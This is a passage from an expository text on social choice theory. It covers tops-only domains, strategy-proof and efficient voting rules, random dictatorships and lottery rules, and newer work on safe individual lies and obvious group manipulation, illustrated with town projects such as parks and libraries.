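Separable preferences over yes/no issues form a tops-only domain, meaning that every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on it depends only on voters' peaks. Every efficient rule is unanimous, so an efficient, strategy-proof rule on this domain would have to ignore everything below the peaks. On any tops-only domain, the loss comes from requiring strategy-proofness and unanimity, and adding the tops-only assumption makes it no worse.

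The peaks in the example also show how few efficient outcomes a tops-only rule can select. A tops-only rule that selected (0,0,0) here would also select it if each voter valued each project she wants at 3 and the other at −1. Every voter would then prefer all three projects, which would give her a total of 5. The same argument excludes (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), so an efficient tops-only rule must select one of the three peaks.

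In *Only a dictatorship is efficient* (2010), Benoît and Kornhauser consider separable preferences over at least three issues, or over two issues of which one has at least three positions. They prove that the only efficient rule that decides each issue separately is a dictatorship. They assume that everyone votes honestly, so the inefficiency comes from deciding the issues separately. Strategy-proofness matters because it forces the town to decide them separately.

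Of the 54 unanimous, strategy-proof rules for the park and the library on the separable domain, only the three dictatorships are efficient. For example, suppose Ana decides the park and Ben the library. Ana's peak is (1,0), a park of size 1 and no library, and she cares most about avoiding a library. Ben's peak is (2,1), and he cares most about a park of size 2. The outcome is (1,1), but both would prefer (2,0). Each decides the issue that matters less to them, and they cannot trade.

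Deciding each issue separately also makes it difficult to treat all alternatives alike. Suppose Ana ranks the options for the pool and the court (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0), and Ben ranks them in the opposite order. If (1,0) and (0,1) swap places in both rankings, equal treatment requires an outcome of (1,0) to become (0,1). But neither voter's preference about the pool or the court has changed, so a rule that decides each facility separately gives the same outcome as before. Benoît and Kornhauser show that, with at least three issues, only dictatorships treat alternatives alike in this way and also respect unanimous preferences on each issue.

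### Strategy-proof lotteries

A lottery rule is strategy-proof if, for every number k, no lie can raise the total probability of a voter's k best alternatives. Equivalently, reporting her true ranking maximizes her expected utility for every utility function that fits that ranking.

Some lottery rules use the whole ranking and still meet this condition. One draws each alternative with a probability proportional to its Borda points. In the first Borda example, the three voters hand out 45 points in total, and Ana's lie moved the win from (2,1) to (3,1). With the lottery, the same lie no longer pays:

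| Ana's k best alternatives | Points if honest | Points if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 26 | 24 |
| 4 | 35 | 31 |
| 5 | 40 | 38 |
| 6 | 45 | 45 |

Ana distributes the same 15 points however she votes, and any false order shifts points toward alternatives she likes less. Rules of this type, called *point voting schemes*, go back to a 1979 paper by Barberà. They are strategy-proof even if all 720 rankings are admissible, but they are not unanimous. If (2,1) is everyone's peak, it gets 15 of the 45 points, so its probability is 1/3.

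Unanimity excludes these schemes but allows random dictatorships, which draw one voter and select her peak, and generalized random dictatorships, which draw a dictator for each issue. Random dictatorships are strategy-proof on every domain.

Neither type removes the loss in the three-project example. The table compares both types with majority voting and with the earlier rule that draws a target at random. All draws use equal probabilities, and all three voters have the same expected score.

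| Rule | Probability of all three projects | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue majority | 1 | −1 |
| Random dictatorship | 0 | −2/3 |
| Separate dictator drawn for each issue | 8/27 | −2/3 |
| Random target | 1/8 | −1/2 |

The random dictatorship always selects some voter's peak, so no other alternative is better for everyone after the draw. Economists call this property *ex-post efficiency*. Before the draw, however, every voter would prefer building nothing for certain, which gives a score of 0. The two rules below it in the table are not even ex-post efficient, because they sometimes select all three projects.

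In their 2018 paper, Chatterji and Zeng prove that, if there are at least three issues, every strategy-proof, ex-post efficient lottery rule on the multidimensional single-peaked domain is a random dictatorship. Part of the proof replaces rankings as described above. If two voters' peaks differ on at least two issues, then for any alternative other than the two peaks, there are rankings with the same peaks under which some other alternative is better for both voters. An ex-post efficient rule gives the original alternative probability zero under those rankings, and because the rule is tops-only, it must do the same under all rankings with those peaks. The theorem does not extend to two issues with an odd number of voters, because choosing the median of the voters' peaks on each issue is then strategy-proof and efficient.

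On several domains, including the single-peaked and lexicographically separable ones, every unanimous, strategy-proof lottery rule is a mixture of deterministic rules with the same properties. According to Chatterji and Zeng, proofs of such results always rely on the tops-only property, and their domain of 14 rankings shows that the result can fail without that property. They conjecture that the result also holds on the multidimensional single-peaked domain.

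### Giving a compromise a chance

Suppose half of the voters share a ranking that begins (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), and the other half share one that begins (3,0), (2,0), (1,0). The compromise property, described earlier, requires a rule to give the shared second choice, (2,0), a positive probability. The property applies when the voters form two groups that differ in size by at most one, each group has a single ranking, and the two peaks and the shared second choice differ on only one issue.

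If the peaks were (1,0) and (2,1) and everyone ranked (1,1) second, a generalized random dictatorship could already select (1,1) by letting one group decide the park and the other the library. Chatterji and Zeng therefore exclude such cases from their definition.

According to their 2019 theorem, a minimally rich, connected-plus domain admits a unanimous, strategy-proof lottery rule with this property only if it is multidimensional single-peaked.

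1. When the two groups have the rankings above, (2,0) has a positive probability. Connected-plus domains are tops-only, so it has the same probability whatever the groups' rankings below the peaks (1,0) and (3,0).
2. Suppose some admissible ranking with peak (1,0) places (3,0) above (2,0), and the first group has this ranking. If its members are honest, the alternatives they like at least as much as (3,0) have a total probability below 1.
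3. If they all report (3,0) as their peak, unanimity gives it probability 1. Changing the reports one at a time, as in the earlier proofs, shows that this violates strategy-proofness.

Every voter with peak (1,0) must therefore rank size 2 above size 3. Similar reasoning excludes cycles. If sizes 1 and 3 were also neighbours, a rule would have to give them a total probability of 1 when they are the two peaks, leaving none for size 2.

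The result depends on assuming that the rule is both unanimous and strategy-proof. On the top-separable domain, where park sizes have no common order, one point voting scheme that counts only first and second choices is strategy-proof and has the compromise property, but it is not unanimous. A rule that selects the shared second choice whenever the peaks differ, and Ana's peak otherwise, is unanimous and has the compromise property, but voters can manipulate it.

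In the example, a rule on the single-peaked domain that draws each size as the target with equal probability selects sizes 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each. With three or more issues, however, any strategy-proof and ex-post efficient rule must be a random dictatorship, so it cannot make such compromises.

### Lies that are safe

Two papers from November 2026 study requirements weaker than strategy-proofness. Both largely assume the tops-only property rather than derive it, and both drop the restrictions on preferences.

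Yoshimura measures how many other voters' reports a voter must see before she can lie safely. A lie is safe if it never leaves her worse off than honesty, whatever the remaining voters report, and sometimes leaves her better off. He considers tops-only rules a natural setting for this question because people often learn others' favourites from discussions before a vote, but rarely their full rankings.

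Three voters choose a park size from 1 to 10 under the rule with both phantom voters at 4. Ana's ideal size is 9, but her second choice is 3, so her preferences are not single-peaked. She knows that Ben will report 2. If she reports 9, the outcome is 4 whatever Cora reports. If she reports 3, the outcome is 3 when Cora reports 3 or less, and 4 otherwise, so lying can help her and never hurts her. Under the ordinary median, the same lie would be risky, because if Cora reported 9, Ana would get 3 instead of her ideal size.

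Yoshimura considers tops-only rules for n voters that are anonymous and unanimous, and under which the winner still wins if another voter switches to it. For every such rule, knowing n/2 reports, rounded up, is enough to make a safe lie possible in some situation. For a median rule with n − 1 phantoms, the smallest number that is enough is 1 + min(ℓ, r), where ℓ and r are the numbers of phantoms at the two ends of the line. If a project needs q votes to pass, the number for that project is the smaller of q and n − q + 1, and the number for the whole rule is the lowest among its projects.

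With an odd number of voters, the ordinary median and simple majority voting on each project are the only rules in their classes that reach the upper limit. But the ordinary median is among the most manipulable rules by Arribillaga and Massó's measure, which counts a profitable lie even if the voter would have to know everyone else's report to use it. Yoshimura's measure seems more relevant for a town where voters' preferences may not be single-peaked but voters probably know little about one another.

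### Lies that a group can recognise

In the three-project example, Ana and Ben can do better by lying together. If both vote for the pool alone, the town builds only the pool, whatever Cora does, and each scores 1. If they vote honestly, the town may build all three projects, and each would then score −1. Issue-by-issue majority is strategy-proof for individual voters with separable preferences, but it doesn't prevent voters from gaining by lying together.

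Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, call a joint lie like this one *obvious*, because the group can see its advantage from option sets alone, without knowing how outsiders will vote. A joint lie is obvious in either of two cases:

- Honesty could lead to an outcome that every member likes less than anything the lie could lead to.
- The lie could lead to an outcome that every member likes more than anything honesty could lead to.

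If voters can have any ranking of three or more alternatives, a tops-only rule that can select every alternative must be a dictatorship to be immune to obvious group lies, meaning lies that a group can easily recognise. For tops-only rules, ruling out these lies is therefore as restrictive as ruling out all lies.

Smaller groups are easier to guard against. Under one rule, a designated voter decides unless all the others agree on a different alternative. This rule is efficient and immune to obvious lies by groups of up to n − 2 voters, but it gives one voter most of the power. A committee that decides yes/no issues separately, without a dictator, is immune to such lies by groups of a given size exactly when no group of that size or smaller can force a decision on any issue. Such committees can therefore protect only against groups smaller than half the electorate. When the number of voters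 is odd, simple majority on every issue gives the most protection of any form of voting by quota.

Arribillaga and colleagues also study rules that use full rankings but always select any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. With at least three voters and three alternatives, all of these rules allow obvious group lies, except when there are exactly four voters and three alternatives. In that case the Borda count is immune. It is also efficient and treats all voters equally, and no immune tops-only rule does both.
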